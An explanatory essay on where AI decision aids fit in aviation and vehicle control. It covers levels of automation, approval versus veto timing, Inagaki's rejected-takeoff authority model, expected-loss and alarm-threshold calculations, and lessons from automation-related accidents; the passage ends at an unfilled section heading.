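# AI decision aids in supervisory control and in real-time vehicle control

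## Supervisory control, real-time control and the argument for treating them differently

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine runs the control loop. Real-time control is the continuous correction, within seconds or less, of a vehicle's attitude (its orientation), course or separation from other traffic. Artificial intelligence (AI) is entering both. Airlines use it to plan routes, railways are trying it for managing delays, power-grid operators are trying it for managing overloaded lines, and aircraft designers want to build it into onboard equipment. The usual view is that AI suits the slower, supervisory work and needs more caution in real-time control.

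In supervisory control, AI is mostly used as a decision aid, a system that gives a person information, a forecast or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Alaska Airlines has used one called Flyways AI since 2021. It combines data on traffic, wind and weather to suggest routes to dispatchers, the ground staff who plan and follow flights. In *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026), Bret Peyton, the airline's head of network operations control, calls Flyways "a decision-making aid" and admits that the dispatchers took some convincing that it would not "run rogue".

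### Three loops in one flight

A control loop repeatedly measures something, compares it with a target and makes a correction. An airliner in flight has several such loops running at once, one inside another. The example here is a four-hour flight with the autopilot on; the flight and all its figures are invented.

The innermost loop holds attitude. A gust pushes the left wing down by two degrees when the target is wings level. The autopilot's computer multiplies that difference by a number that engineers fixed in advance, moves the control surfaces accordingly, and measures again a fraction of a second later. In its simplest form the rule is

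u = K(r − y)

where r is the target, y the measured value, K the fixed multiplier (engineers call it the gain) and u the movement of the control surface. Working autopilots add further terms, for instance for how fast the error is changing, but the principle is the same. The loop repeats many times a second for as long as the autopilot is on.

An outer loop around this inner loop controls the aircraft's course. If the aircraft drifts half a mile to the right of its planned track, for example, the navigation computer compares its position with the track and gives the inner loop a new target, a gentle bank to the left. This brings the aircraft back to the track in a minute or two.

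The outermost loop controls the route. A dispatcher sees thunderstorms forming across a stretch that the aircraft will reach in two hours, and a decision aid suggests a path further north. The dispatcher compares fuel and arrival times and talks to the crew. The crew then enters the new waypoints, and perhaps nobody changes the route again for an hour.

Each loop supplies the target for the one inside it: the route sets the track, the track sets the bank angle, and the bank angle sets the movement of the control surfaces. The pilot supervises the two inner loops when the autopilot is on and is part of them when it is off. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes how the division of control between pilot and automation changes during a flight. Pilots usually steer both sideways and vertically at takeoff, may leave vertical steering to automation in the climb, often hand over both in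 cruise, and may take one back for the descent. Inagaki calls this trading control. In sharing control, by contrast, person and machine work on the same function at the same time, as a driver does with power steering.

The term "supervisory control" applies somewhat loosely to a dispatcher, since a crew sits between the dispatcher and the autopilot. But like other supervisory controllers, the dispatcher sets a goal, watches, and steps in when the situation changes.

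### Ten levels and four functions

Much of the vocabulary for dividing work between people and computers comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. If a person steers by hand and every correction must travel to the machine and back, the delay can make the control loop unstable. Supervisory control avoids this by having a computer at the machine run the fast loop, while the person sends instructions and waits for results.

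An experimental arm of the same period could take a nut off a bolt in this way. The operator guided the arm onto the nut once, recorded the position and set the grip strength. The computer then gave the nut half a turn, pulled, and measured the resistance. High resistance meant the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back, let go and turned again. Once the nut came free, the computer returned control to the operator.

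How much to hand over is a matter of degree, and Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale for it. In the short form that Inagaki gives, after a later version by Sheridan, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lays out all the possible actions.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
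6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
10. It acts on its own and takes no account of the person.

A decision aid in the strict sense stays within levels 2 to 4. The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of doing nothing. A distracted operator who fails to respond blocks the action under approval (level 5) but lets it through under veto (level 6). From level 7 upwards the machine holds the authority, meaning the power to make the decision that takes effect, regardless of who is accountable for the outcome.

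A single level of automation cannot describe a whole aircraft or control room, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. A designer can choose a different level for each. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings complained that students take the level numbers too literally, even though a single mission will contain several levels that vary with the task and the phase of flight.

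Aviation has a familiar system for each function. Radar, for example, acquires information. A system that acquires information can also delay reporting what it detects. Inagaki describes an engine fire during takeoff, when the sensors may register the fire but the alarm bell stays silent until the aircraft has reached, say, 400 feet, because the designers judged that ringing it earlier would do more harm than good.

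The enhanced ground proximity warning system is an example of information analysis. It combines the aircraft's position, altitude and flight path with a worldwide terrain database, and colours the ground on the pilots' display red, amber or green according to its height relative to the aircraft. The system does an analysis that the pilots could in principle do from a chart, and leaves them to decide how to respond.

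The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) performs decision selection. When another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS issues an instruction such as "climb", and the pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. Inagaki puts it at level 4, because the pilots may disregard the instruction if they are certain that it is wrong. TCAS is therefore a decision aid by the definition above, even though it works in real time. Whether a system only advises is a separate question from how fast its user must respond, although people often treat them as the same.

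An autopilot that flies the planned track in cruise automates action implementation. The warning systems that Inagaki describes, TCAS and the ground proximity warning system, could not move the controls themselves. He doubts that this limit is always wise. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a ground warning, but they had earlier extended the speed brake to descend and did not stow it, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the speed brake when the pilots applied full thrust could have prevented the accident.

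An older approach tried to fix the division of labour permanently. A list edited by Paul Fitts in 1951 assigned quick responses, repetition and computation to machines, and perception, improvisation and judgement to people. Critics found the list too general and lacking in numbers, and Sheridan mainly wanted to keep its idea that people and machines complement each other.

Under that division, the machine handles the fast loop. Cummings argued similarly at the National Academies workshop that basic skills can be straightforward to automate given good sensors, and that the hard cases are tasks that call for expertise under uncertainty. This seems to contradict the usual view that AI calls for the most caution in the fast loop, since machines are good at quick correction. The explanation depends on what sort of machine is in the loop.

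### Automation, learned components and language-model assistants

People often use "AI" and "automation" as synonyms, which causes much confusion. Automation means that a machine does a task a person would otherwise do, and it need not involve learning. The Boeing 727 of 1964 had a yaw damper, which counteracted the rolling and swaying that swept-wing aircraft are prone to. Its autopilot could hold an attitude that the pilot set with a knob, keep a constant altitude, and follow a radio beam down towards the runway. Both systems followed rules like the one for the invented flight above, with gains that engineers chose and could explain.

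A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that engineers wrote. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes this as the defining difficulty, and its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes such software as "learned, rather than designed". In conventional engineering, a designer starts from what the aircraft must do, derives what each system and then each part must do, and can justify every step by the one before it. A neural network can't be justified this way. It may consist of thousands of numerical weights, each used in simple arithmetic, and nobody can trace a given weight back to a requirement. An engineer can write down the reason for the gain K in the attitude loop, but usually can't do so for a single weight in a network.

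The FAA also distinguishes software that learned before it entered service from software that keeps learning while in use. Developers can test the first kind as a finished product and retest it after each update. The second kind has no finished version to approve, and the agency regards its assurance as a research topic. The roadmap treats problems between people and automation as human-factors problems unless the AI adds a risk that other automation lacks. For example, a pilot can lose track of which autopilot mode is active whether or not the autopilot uses a neural network.

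Language-model assistants are one family of learned components. They learn from large amounts of text, and they take requests and reply in ordinary language. In a control room, an assistant might summarise a weather bulletin or draft a handover note. Its characteristic failure is a fluent but untrue statement, which is different from moving a control surface too far. The FAA warns that when companies prepare documents with AI, the content can be "inaccurate, misleading, or entirely false".

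A buyer cannot tell from a product's label which of these they are getting. Rose says Flyways processes data on traffic, wind and weather to anticipate what will happen during a flight. That description would fit a trained forecasting model, a route optimiser with hand-written rules, or a mixture of the two. Its output is a suggested route, so evidence about chatbots is of little use in judging it.

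These distinctions reconcile the usual view with the Fitts list. The caution is about learned components in the fast loop, because the old way of showing that software is safe does not work for them and a person has little chance to step in. Few people object to machines in that loop as such, since autopilots have held attitude for decades.

### The argument in four premises

American officials have publicly expressed versions of the usual view. Travel Tomorrow reported in April 2026 that the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, had ruled out replacing air traffic controllers with AI, saying "AI is a tool, but we do not replace humans". Two months later his department chose Air Space Intelligence, the company behind Flyways, to build new software for managing national air traffic. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, describes the main benefit as coordinating schedules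 and flight paths days, weeks or even months before takeoff.

Part of the reasoning appears in research on infrastructure. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, note that air traffic management runs on several time scales, from strategic planning years or months ahead to tactical control of aircraft already in flight. Where planners balance traffic against capacity up to seven days in advance, they write, people have "ample time to review automated recommendations". That is one step of an argument whose other steps tend to go unspoken. Written out in full, it has four premises:

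1. Supervisory tasks leave people time to check an aid's advice before they act on it.
2. People who check the advice catch the errors that matter.
3. When they miss an error, they can usually reverse its effects before serious harm follows.
4. Real-time control lacks all three: the time to check, the person who catches the error, and the chance to reverse it.

Therefore AI decision aids suit supervisory work, and AI in real-time control needs more caution.

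A small calculation shows how the premises work together. Let e be the chance that a given piece of advice contains a dangerous error, c the share of those errors that people catch, and r the share of the missed ones that people reverse in time. The chance of harm from one piece of advice is then

h = e × (1 − c) × (1 − r)

In an invented example, one recommendation in 100 is dangerously wrong, people catch nine in ten of those errors (c = 0.9), and they reverse nine in ten of the rest (r = 0.9), so one recommendation in 10,000 causes harm. If equally fallible software runs where nobody can check or reverse its output, c and r are both zero, and one output in 100 causes harm. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from the people around the software and the time they have to act.

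The same calculation shows where the argument could fail. If people catch only half the errors and can reverse only half of what they miss, one recommendation in 400 leads to harm, and the advantage of supervisory work falls from a hundredfold to fourfold. Time to check, the first premise, matters only because c cannot rise above zero without it, so time that people don't spend checking gives no protection.

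The conclusion still allows learned software in a fast loop, but designers have to make it safe by some means other than a human check. The premises are claims about how people and machines behave in practice, and the following sections test them against real systems and experiments, beginning with how much time a decision leaves for a human check.

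## How much time a decision leaves for human judgement

The time window of a decision runs from the first sign of a problem to the last moment when action still helps. A person rarely gets all of it, because sensors must pick up the problem and software must classify it before an alert sounds. If the window lasts W seconds and these steps take d seconds, the person has t = W − d seconds.

The time left for human judgement varies widely, even among warnings that all demand immediate action. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) reports that the enhanced ground proximity warning system gives a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a possible impact with terrain and a warning 20 to 30 seconds before, and the climb uses up some of that time. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds ahead, while the dispatcher in the invented flight had two hours.

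### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

A person's response has four steps, and any of them can use up the time available. The first is noticing the problem, and automation can hide much of it. In 1985, the rightmost engine of a Boeing 747 failed at 41,000 feet near San Francisco. The autopilot counteracted the resulting yaw by lowering the left wing. The pilots were watching the falling airspeed, and the autopilot gave them no clear indication of how much it was correcting. When the captain disconnected it to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived, and he regained control at 9,500 feet.

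Operators can misunderstand a situation even when all the information is on display. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, but they had left the selector in a different mode. The computer therefore treated the input as a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet per minute. As Inagaki recounts, the crew did not notice until the last second, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

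People take longer to decide when they first want to know the cause of a problem. In *Rejected Takeoffs Reconsidered*, in the magazine Flying, an airline pilot describes hesitating during a rejected take-off (one the crew abandons on the runway) because they wanted to diagnose the fault. The pilot's remedy is to do this thinking before the flight, by reviewing recent maintenance and likely emergencies in the briefing.

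A person can make the right decision and still carry out the wrong action, an error known as an action slip. AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, discusses action slips in connection with a Boeing 777 crew's inadvertent rejected take-off. In a capture error, for example, a habitual movement replaces the less familiar one the pilot intended. In a mode error, the pilot makes a movement that would be right in another context.

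### Approval and veto against the clock

An invented example shows how quickly oversight disappears as the window shrinks. Suppose that an operator's response times, over all four steps, follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve) with a median of 8 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. Half the responses then take less than 8 seconds, about two thirds take between 5 and 13, and a few take much longer. The chance of an answer within t seconds is

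P(in time) = Φ((ln t − ln 8) / 0.5)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With 5 seconds available this is Φ(−0.94), or about 17%. With 10 seconds it is 67%, and with 60 seconds the operator almost always answers in time.

Suppose a machine makes 100 proposals, 5 of them wrong, and the operator has 5 seconds to answer each one and judges correctly whenever that is enough time. If proposals need the operator's approval, nearly 80 of the 95 good ones expire unanswered, and the events they were meant to prevent occur. If proposals take effect unless the operator vetoes them, all the good ones take effect, but so do about 4 of the 5 bad ones. The operator then formally supervises every action but stops only about one bad proposal in the 100, so the system's safety depends almost entirely on how often the machine is right.

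Both problems nearly disappear at 60 seconds if the operator is paying attention. An operator who is away from the screen one time in twenty misses at least 5% of the proposals at any of these window lengths. A timely answer also doesn't show that the operator checked the proposal, because people can meet almost any deadline by pressing "approve" without reading.

Inagaki reports a simulation study with Furukawa and Niwa that also compared approval and veto, in an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear power station. They simulated the tasks needed to shut off coolant flow in a pipe, under various assumptions about how reliable the operators and the automation were. Veto (level 6) gave the shortest expected completion time, and acting first and informing the operator afterwards (level 7) gave the lowest mental workload. Approval (level 5) was best on neither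 measure. But the operators were simulated too, and speed and workload do not show how often a person would have stopped a wrong action.

Road vehicles offer a cleaner comparison, since a computer can either warn the driver or brake by itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a car whose driver has not reacted to hard braking by the vehicle in front. Let a be the chance that the computer recognises the danger, b the chance that it correctly registers the driver's inaction, and w the chance that the driver responds to a warning in time. If the computer's errors in the two judgements are independent, then

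P(accident avoided by warning) = a × b × w

P(accident avoided by automatic braking) = a × b

Unlike automatic braking, a warning also depends on the factor w, the human response. With invented values of a = 0.95, b = 0.98 and w = 0.5, automatic braking avoids 93% of the accidents and a warning avoids 47%.

The two designs give false alarms equally often, but a needless warning annoys the driver and reduces trust, while needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. Designers can reduce false alarms by having the computer collect more data before it reacts, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a later warning leaves the driver less time. In the lognormal example, one extra second of sensor checking cuts the time available from 10 seconds to 9 and the share of timely responses from 67% to 59%. Automatic braking avoids this loss because it doesn't require a human response.

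Whether supervisory tasks leave people time to check an AI's suggestions, as the usual view assumes, depends on workload as well as on how long each decision can wait. A dispatcher choosing a route two hours ahead has more time for that decision than a driver has in real-time control, but may have many other suggestions to check in the same period. Suppose a dispatcher receives 30 route suggestions in an hour and needs four minutes to check each properly. Checking them all would take two hours. If suggestions keep arriving at that rate, half will go unchecked, even if each decision can wait an hour or more. Suggestions are also likely to pile up in bad weather, when the advice matters most.

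### Inagaki's model of the rejected take-off

An engine failure on the runway can leave a pilot one or two seconds to decide whether to stop or continue the take-off. Before each take-off, the crew has a decision speed, V1, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. The pilot should stop if an engine fails below V1, but at or above V1 should continue, climb away on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. To stop, the pilot must take the first action by V1, so the decision has to come slightly earlier.

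The rule is simple, but in those one or two seconds the pilot must recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. In two seconds, an aircraft travelling at 140 knots and accelerating by 4 knots a second (illustrative figures) covers about 150 metres and gains 8 knots. Most high-speed rejected take-offs end safely, but *Factors Affecting Pilot Decision-Making in Rejected Takeoffs*, a conference paper, reports four incidents and accidents from 1988 to the time of writing, two of which destroyed the aircraft.

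Inagaki's model begins when an engine-failure alert sounds, and its first assumption is that the alert may be false. Real failures are so rare that even a few false alerts can make up a large share of all alerts. Hypothetically, if an engine fails in one take-off in 100,000 and the sensor always reports it, but the sensor also gives one false alert in 100,000 take-offs, then half of all alerts are false.

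The second assumption is that the pilot may mistake a true alert for a false one, or a false one for a true one, or hesitate because they can't tell which it is. A burst tyre, a bird strike or an engine fire can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure. The third assumption is that wrong decisions and late decisions both have bad consequences, which depend on the circumstances.

Inagaki uses these assumptions to calculate the expected loss given that an alert has sounded, which is the average loss weighted by the probability of each outcome. The next section examines this criterion. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot may hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed. Between the two, the better choice depends on the situation. Inagaki therefore concludes in a 2000 paper on the model that the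 decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

A much simplified example, which uses invented penalties and not Inagaki's equations, shows why authority shifts between pilot and computer. It assumes that half the alerts are false. When the computer has authority, it stops the aircraft at every alert below V1. When the pilot has authority, he or she judges correctly in seven cases out of ten and hesitates in the other three.

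- Far below V1, a needless stop costs 2 points and a hesitation only 1, because plenty of runway remains. The expected loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1 with the computer in charge and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 with the pilot, so the pilot should decide.
- Just below V1, a needless stop costs 20, because hard braking at high speed is risky, and a hesitation costs 100, because the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. The expected loss is now 10 with the computer and 30 with the pilot, so the computer should decide.

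With these numbers, a pilot who hesitated in fewer than one case in ten should keep authority even at speeds just below V1. The result therefore depends more on how often pilots hesitate than on any general superiority of machines.

A pilot who sees an "engine failure" message must work out under pressure whether it means "stop", as it does before V1, or "go", as it does after. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead, and it worked better in their experiment than the conventional caution. However, an "Abort" message can be right at one moment and dangerously wrong a second later, a weakness they call time-fragility. Inagaki reports that in other experiments by the same three researchers, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority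 shifted between pilot and computer.

### The case for human final authority

Inagaki cites Charles Billings and David Woods, two researchers on cockpit automation, for the opposite principle, that a human must always keep final authority over the automation. This principle belongs to an approach called human-centred automation. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry thought it "highly questionable" that handing functions to machines always makes the whole system safer.

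The best argument for the principle is that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen during a system's lifetime, so someone present has to deal with what they missed. This argument does not require people to be more accurate than machines on average. A computer can also fail through faulty hardware, software errors or bad data, and may give no sign of it. A person who notices the mistake can still correct it if they have final authority, but may be unable to if the computer has it. Giving the computer final authority may not save work either, because its operators then have to watch it constantly for errors.

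In 1994, an Airbus A300-600R crashed at Nagoya after its pilot and autopilot made opposing control inputs. The pilot had accidentally commanded a go-around, an abandoned landing followed by a climb, and then decided to land after all without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot treated his downward push on the controls as a disturbance and countered it. He pushed harder, and the aircraft eventually stalled.

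False alerts provide a more everyday argument against giving a computer authority to stop a take-off. In *Should Pilots Rethink Go/No-Go Decision*, Finfrock (2015) describes a pilot named Runik who was taking off from Tokyo when, just before V1, a red message indicated that the flaps were wrongly set. Flaps are the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed, and without them he would have been 100 knots too slow. He continued, and the aircraft climbed safely. Maintenance staff later found a faulty switch. A computer with authority to stop, relying on that switch, would have braked hard at high speed when there was no need. Runik made the right decision, but he had not worked out that the message was false when he made it. He realised only several minutes later, above 10,000 feet, that a real flap error would have triggered the alert as soon as he applied take-off power.

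Inagaki replies that the principle can require human control just when a person has no capacity left to exercise it. He quotes William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive aids, who argued that people need an aid most when they have the fewest resources for dealing with it. Anyone with time to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task alone. Inagaki accepts that computers fail, and his take-off model includes false alerts. He objects to deciding in advance who should have control in every situation, without calculating the consequences of each arrangement.

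In his 2005 lecture, Inagaki also offers a kind of compromise, in which a machine may take an emergency action without an order at that moment if the operator approved such actions beforehand. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on combat aircraft works similarly. It first warns the pilot to pull up, and takes control and flies the manoeuvre only if the pilot does not do so forcefully. Inagaki would also add a level 6.5 to the ten-level scale, at which the machine announces what it is about to do and then does it, so that the person is at least not surprised. Prior approval lets people make the judgement before the emergency, when they have more time, much as a crew fixes V1 before take-off. But people can approve in advance only what they can foresee, and this limitation was the starting point for defenders of human final authority.

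The take-off model supports Inagaki's argument against an absolute version of the principle, but the proof applies only to the model, whose assumptions are narrow. They allow for a false alert from the sensor, but not for a design fault in the computer that would act on it or for confusion over who is in charge. They also leave out emergencies unrelated to engines. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *Safety Briefing Note 17 Rejected Takeoffs* describes a Boeing 737 at Amsterdam in 2019 that began its take-off run at night on a taxiway. Neither pilot noticed, and they stopped only when air traffic control told them to. At East Midlands in 2020, a captain took control from the first officer and stopped above V1 because of windshear (a sudden change in the wind), which company procedures expressly ruled out as a reason to do so. In the first case, the crew needed information from outside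 the cockpit. The second is the kind of human error that worries Inagaki, although a computer limited to engine failures would not have prevented it.

The model also assumes that the pilot's tendency to hesitate is fixed, but airlines have worked to reduce it. The insurance broker Gallagher (2026) reports a dramatic fall in runway overruns after rejected take-offs. It credits clearer procedures that made crews "go-minded", automated spoilers, and automatic brakes with a special setting for rejected take-offs. Because several changes were made together, the broker's account cannot show how much each contributed. In terms of the four steps, the changes left deciding to the pilot but made the choice simpler, and they sped up acting by automating the braking.

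Leaving decisions to humans is much less of a drawback when there is more time. If an air traffic controller has minutes to act, the few seconds that a human decision takes are seldom worth saving. Inagaki notes that a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that air traffic control could automate the gathering and analysis of information to a high degree, but that human controllers should make the decisions, apart from some aids then in development.

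### Who decides when control changes hands

When authority can pass between a person and a machine, someone or something has to decide when it does. This problem barely arises when the two share control, since neither has to hand over. Inagaki describes three kinds of sharing. A machine can extend a person's abilities, as power steering extends the driver's strength. It can relieve the person of part of the effort, as a lane-keeping system does by adding some force to the steering. Or the two can partition the function, with the driver steering while the car controls its speed.

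Trading control is harder than sharing it, because one side must stop and the other start. Adaptive automation trades or shares control according to fixed criteria, such as rules about workload or performance. If a change of wind forces a crew onto a runway without equipment for automatic landing, they have to take over from the autopilot, but this is not adaptive automation, because no such rule prompted the change.

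Designers have tried three kinds of trigger for shifting tasks between a person and automation. The simplest is a critical event, such as an engine alert near V1, the takeoff decision speed. This is easy to build if the event is easy to define, but it takes little account of how the person is coping. The second kind estimates the person's workload from measures such as heart rate or pupil size, and shifts tasks when workload leaves a set range. It adapts to individuals, but some dislike the monitoring, and it may react only after performance has dropped. The third uses a model to predict overload, but good models of human performance are hard to build.

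Whichever trigger a designer picks, either the person or the computer can have the final say over switching, and laboratory evidence on which works better is mixed. In one of the experiments Inagaki reviews, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to hand a tracking task to automation. In another, letting the computer choose worked better when workload could change abruptly. Tired participants were also less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to use it. In a comparison of 15-, 30- and 60-second switching cycles, very short cycles disrupted performance.

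People may also refuse to accept a switch to machine control even when it is calculated to be the better choice. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied this problem in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* because they did not think people could be assumed to accept such machine authority. Later driving-simulator experiments described by Inagaki and Sheridan partly answer the question. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they wanted to make, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did and the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more readily tolerate a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that forbids what they want to do. For lane changes, they propose stiffening the steering wheel slightly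 instead, so that a determined driver can still change lanes.

Human crews also have to settle who has the authority to decide. *Rejected Takeoff Authority*, in Business & Commercial Aviation (2019), describes a common airline rule under which only the captain may abort a take-off, while the first officer may only announce the problem. The rule makes clear who decides, but the announcement and the captain's reaction take seconds.

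Handing control back from a machine to a person can be slower still, because the person must understand both the situation and what the automation has been doing about it. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper on automation that reaches its limits, warns that this may take longer than handling the task without automation from the start. Skills also fade when people seldom use them. An early enough request for help from the machine would ease the problem, but the machine must first detect that it needs help. Itoh (2015), in *Towards smooth and safe trading of control from machine to human*, observes that a system that misreads the situation cannot issue the request. The driver or pilot then gets no alert and has to notice the problem unaided in whatever time is left.

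## What an error costs and whether it can be undone

Inagaki's take-off model gives authority to the pilot or the computer, whichever has the lower expected loss. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, applied a similar expected-loss comparison to the simpler choice of whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. Their criterion compares only how often each is wrong and how much loss the errors cause, and ignores how fast each responds.

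A miss is a failure to report a real problem, and a false alarm reports a problem that does not exist. The miss rate is the share of real failures that a person or machine misses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases in which either reports a failure. If p is the chance that a failure is present, then in simplified form automation is the better choice when

p × cost of a miss × (human miss rate − machine miss rate) > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm × (machine false-alarm rate − human false-alarm rate)

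The left side is the cost the machine avoids by missing fewer failures, and the right side is the cost of its extra false alarms. The original method also counts the benefits of correct decisions, which fit into the same formula. If detecting a failure brings a benefit of 50 and missing it costs 950, the cost of a miss in the formula is 1,000, the difference between the two outcomes. Likewise, the cost of a false alarm is the difference between a false alarm and correctly doing nothing.

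In an invented example, a failure is present in one case in 1,000. The person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases. The machine misses only 2% but raises a false alarm in 10% of normal cases. Each false alarm costs 1. Over 100,000 cases, 100 of them real failures, the results are:

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 999 | 9,990 |
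| Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 | 20,999 | 11,990 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 | 2,999 | 10,190 |

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 1,000, automation prevents 0.18 units per case through fewer misses and adds 0.09 through extra false alarms, so it is better than the person. If a miss does 100 units of harm, automation prevents only 0.018 units per case and still adds 0.09, so the person is better. The two are equally good when a miss does about 500 times as much harm as a false alarm. A claim that an AI detects failures better than people therefore means little without the relative harm of misses and false alarms.

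The result also depends on the alarm threshold, which the designer can change. In signal detection theory, the threshold is how much evidence a detector needs before it raises an alarm, and sensitivity (d′) is how well it tells failures from normal cases. If the readings for failures and normal cases follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. In the example, d′ is about 3.3 for the machine and 3.2 for the person, so they are almost equally sensitive, and the machine gives more false alarms mainly because its threshold is lower. If the designer raised the threshold until the machine gave false alarms in only 1% of normal cases, it would miss about 16% of failures, compared with the person's 20%, and would do slightly better than the person at either cost.

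Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard rule for the best threshold. A detector should raise the alarm when the evidence is more than β times as likely under a failure as in normal operation, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In the example, β is about 1 if a miss costs 1,000 and about 10 if it costs 100. If a machine raises too many alarms, its designer should try a new threshold before giving the job back to a person.

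### When one alarm in a hundred is real

With its original threshold, the machine raises 10,088 alarms in 100,000 cases, and only 98 of them, about 1%, are real, even though it catches 98% of failures. As with engine alerts before take-off, most alarms are false because real failures are rare. If failures occurred in one case in ten, about half of the same machine's alarms would be real. With one failure in 1,000 cases, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.1% to reach that proportion.

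An operator who gets about a hundred false alarms for every real one has good reason to stop responding. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes two ways of depending on an alert. Compliance means acting when the alert sounds, and it falls as false alarms become more common (the "cry wolf" effect). Reliance means assuming all is well while the alert is silent, and it falls as misses become more common. According to the paper, the data tend to support both patterns.

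The cry-wolf effect can reverse the result of the calculation, because the machine's 2% miss rate holds only if every alarm leads to action. Suppose the machine only warns a person, who ignores half the alarms at random. Then 51% of real failures go unanswered (the 2% that the machine misses and half of the remaining 98%), compared with 20% for the person working alone. Ignoring about 18% of the alarms is enough to cancel the machine's advantage in misses, so the same software may be worth using if it acts automatically but not if it only warns a person.

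Where alarms are highly reliable, the operator may have nothing to add. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives the example of an alert that reports an empty container in a milk plant. When the operator agrees with the alert, the chance that the container is empty is 0.99997. Inspecting an empty container costs 750 shekels, while starting the cleaning process on one that still holds milk costs 5,040. The expected cost is therefore almost 750 shekels for inspecting and well under one shekel for cleaning straight away. Even when the operator suspects that the alert is false, obeying it is cheaper. By the paper's measure, the operator has zero responsibility for the outcome, despite being the one who starts the cleaning.

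### Severity, recovery and delay

A single figure for the consequences of a miss combines three things that need separate estimates. Severity is the harm an error does if it is not undone. Reversibility is the chance of undoing it before that harm occurs. Delay is how long the error goes unnoticed, which limits the time left to undo it.

Reversibility can change the choice between person and machine. Suppose that an uncorrected miss does 1,000 points of damage, but people recover from nine in ten misses with negligible damage. The average miss then does 100 points of damage, and the person becomes the better choice in the example above. Although reversibility is usually a reason to trust AI with a task, here it favors the person because the machine's advantage was that it missed so little, and reversibility makes misses less harmful. It would help a machine that missed more than the person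 but gave fewer false alarms. False alarms can also be hard to undo. For example, a pilot who has braked hard at high speed for a false alert cannot safely resume the take-off.

Delay can turn a small error into a fatal one. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes the loss of a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 in 1983. The pilots engaged the autopilot in heading mode two minutes after leaving Anchorage, but the inertial navigation system that should have taken over apparently never engaged. The only sign was probably an amber light that should have been green. As the aircraft drifted off its route, the crew had plenty of time to correct the course, but in the dark they could not see where they were. The aircraft entered Soviet airspace, where a fighter pilot mistook it for a military aircraft and shot it down.

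Automation can also hide a problem until it is too late to recover. On an ATR-72 near Chicago in 1994, ice built up more on the right wing than on the left, and the autopilot countered a growing tendency to turn right. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disengaged as designed, and the aircraft rolled sharply. The crew had seen the ice but did not know how much the autopilot was correcting, and they could not regain control. In 1972, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 over the Florida Everglades were so busy with a landing-gear light that they did not notice the autopilot was no longer holding altitude, and the aircraft descended slowly into the swamp.

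These accidents weaken the third premise of the usual view, that in supervisory work people can usually reverse a missed error before it causes serious harm. People may have hours to change a decision, but whether they can undo an error depends on how much of that time is left when someone discovers it. Some slow decisions also become hard to reverse abruptly. A dispatcher who orders too little fuel can easily correct the order while the aircraft is at the gate, but after take-off the remedy may be a diversion.

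Sheridan and Nadler reviewed 37 accidents in aviation and other fields. In their lessons, they treat human error as inevitable and emphasise quick recovery. They also advise designers to identify conditions from which a system cannot recover, and to block the paths to them with interlocks, guards and warnings.

### What an average leaves out

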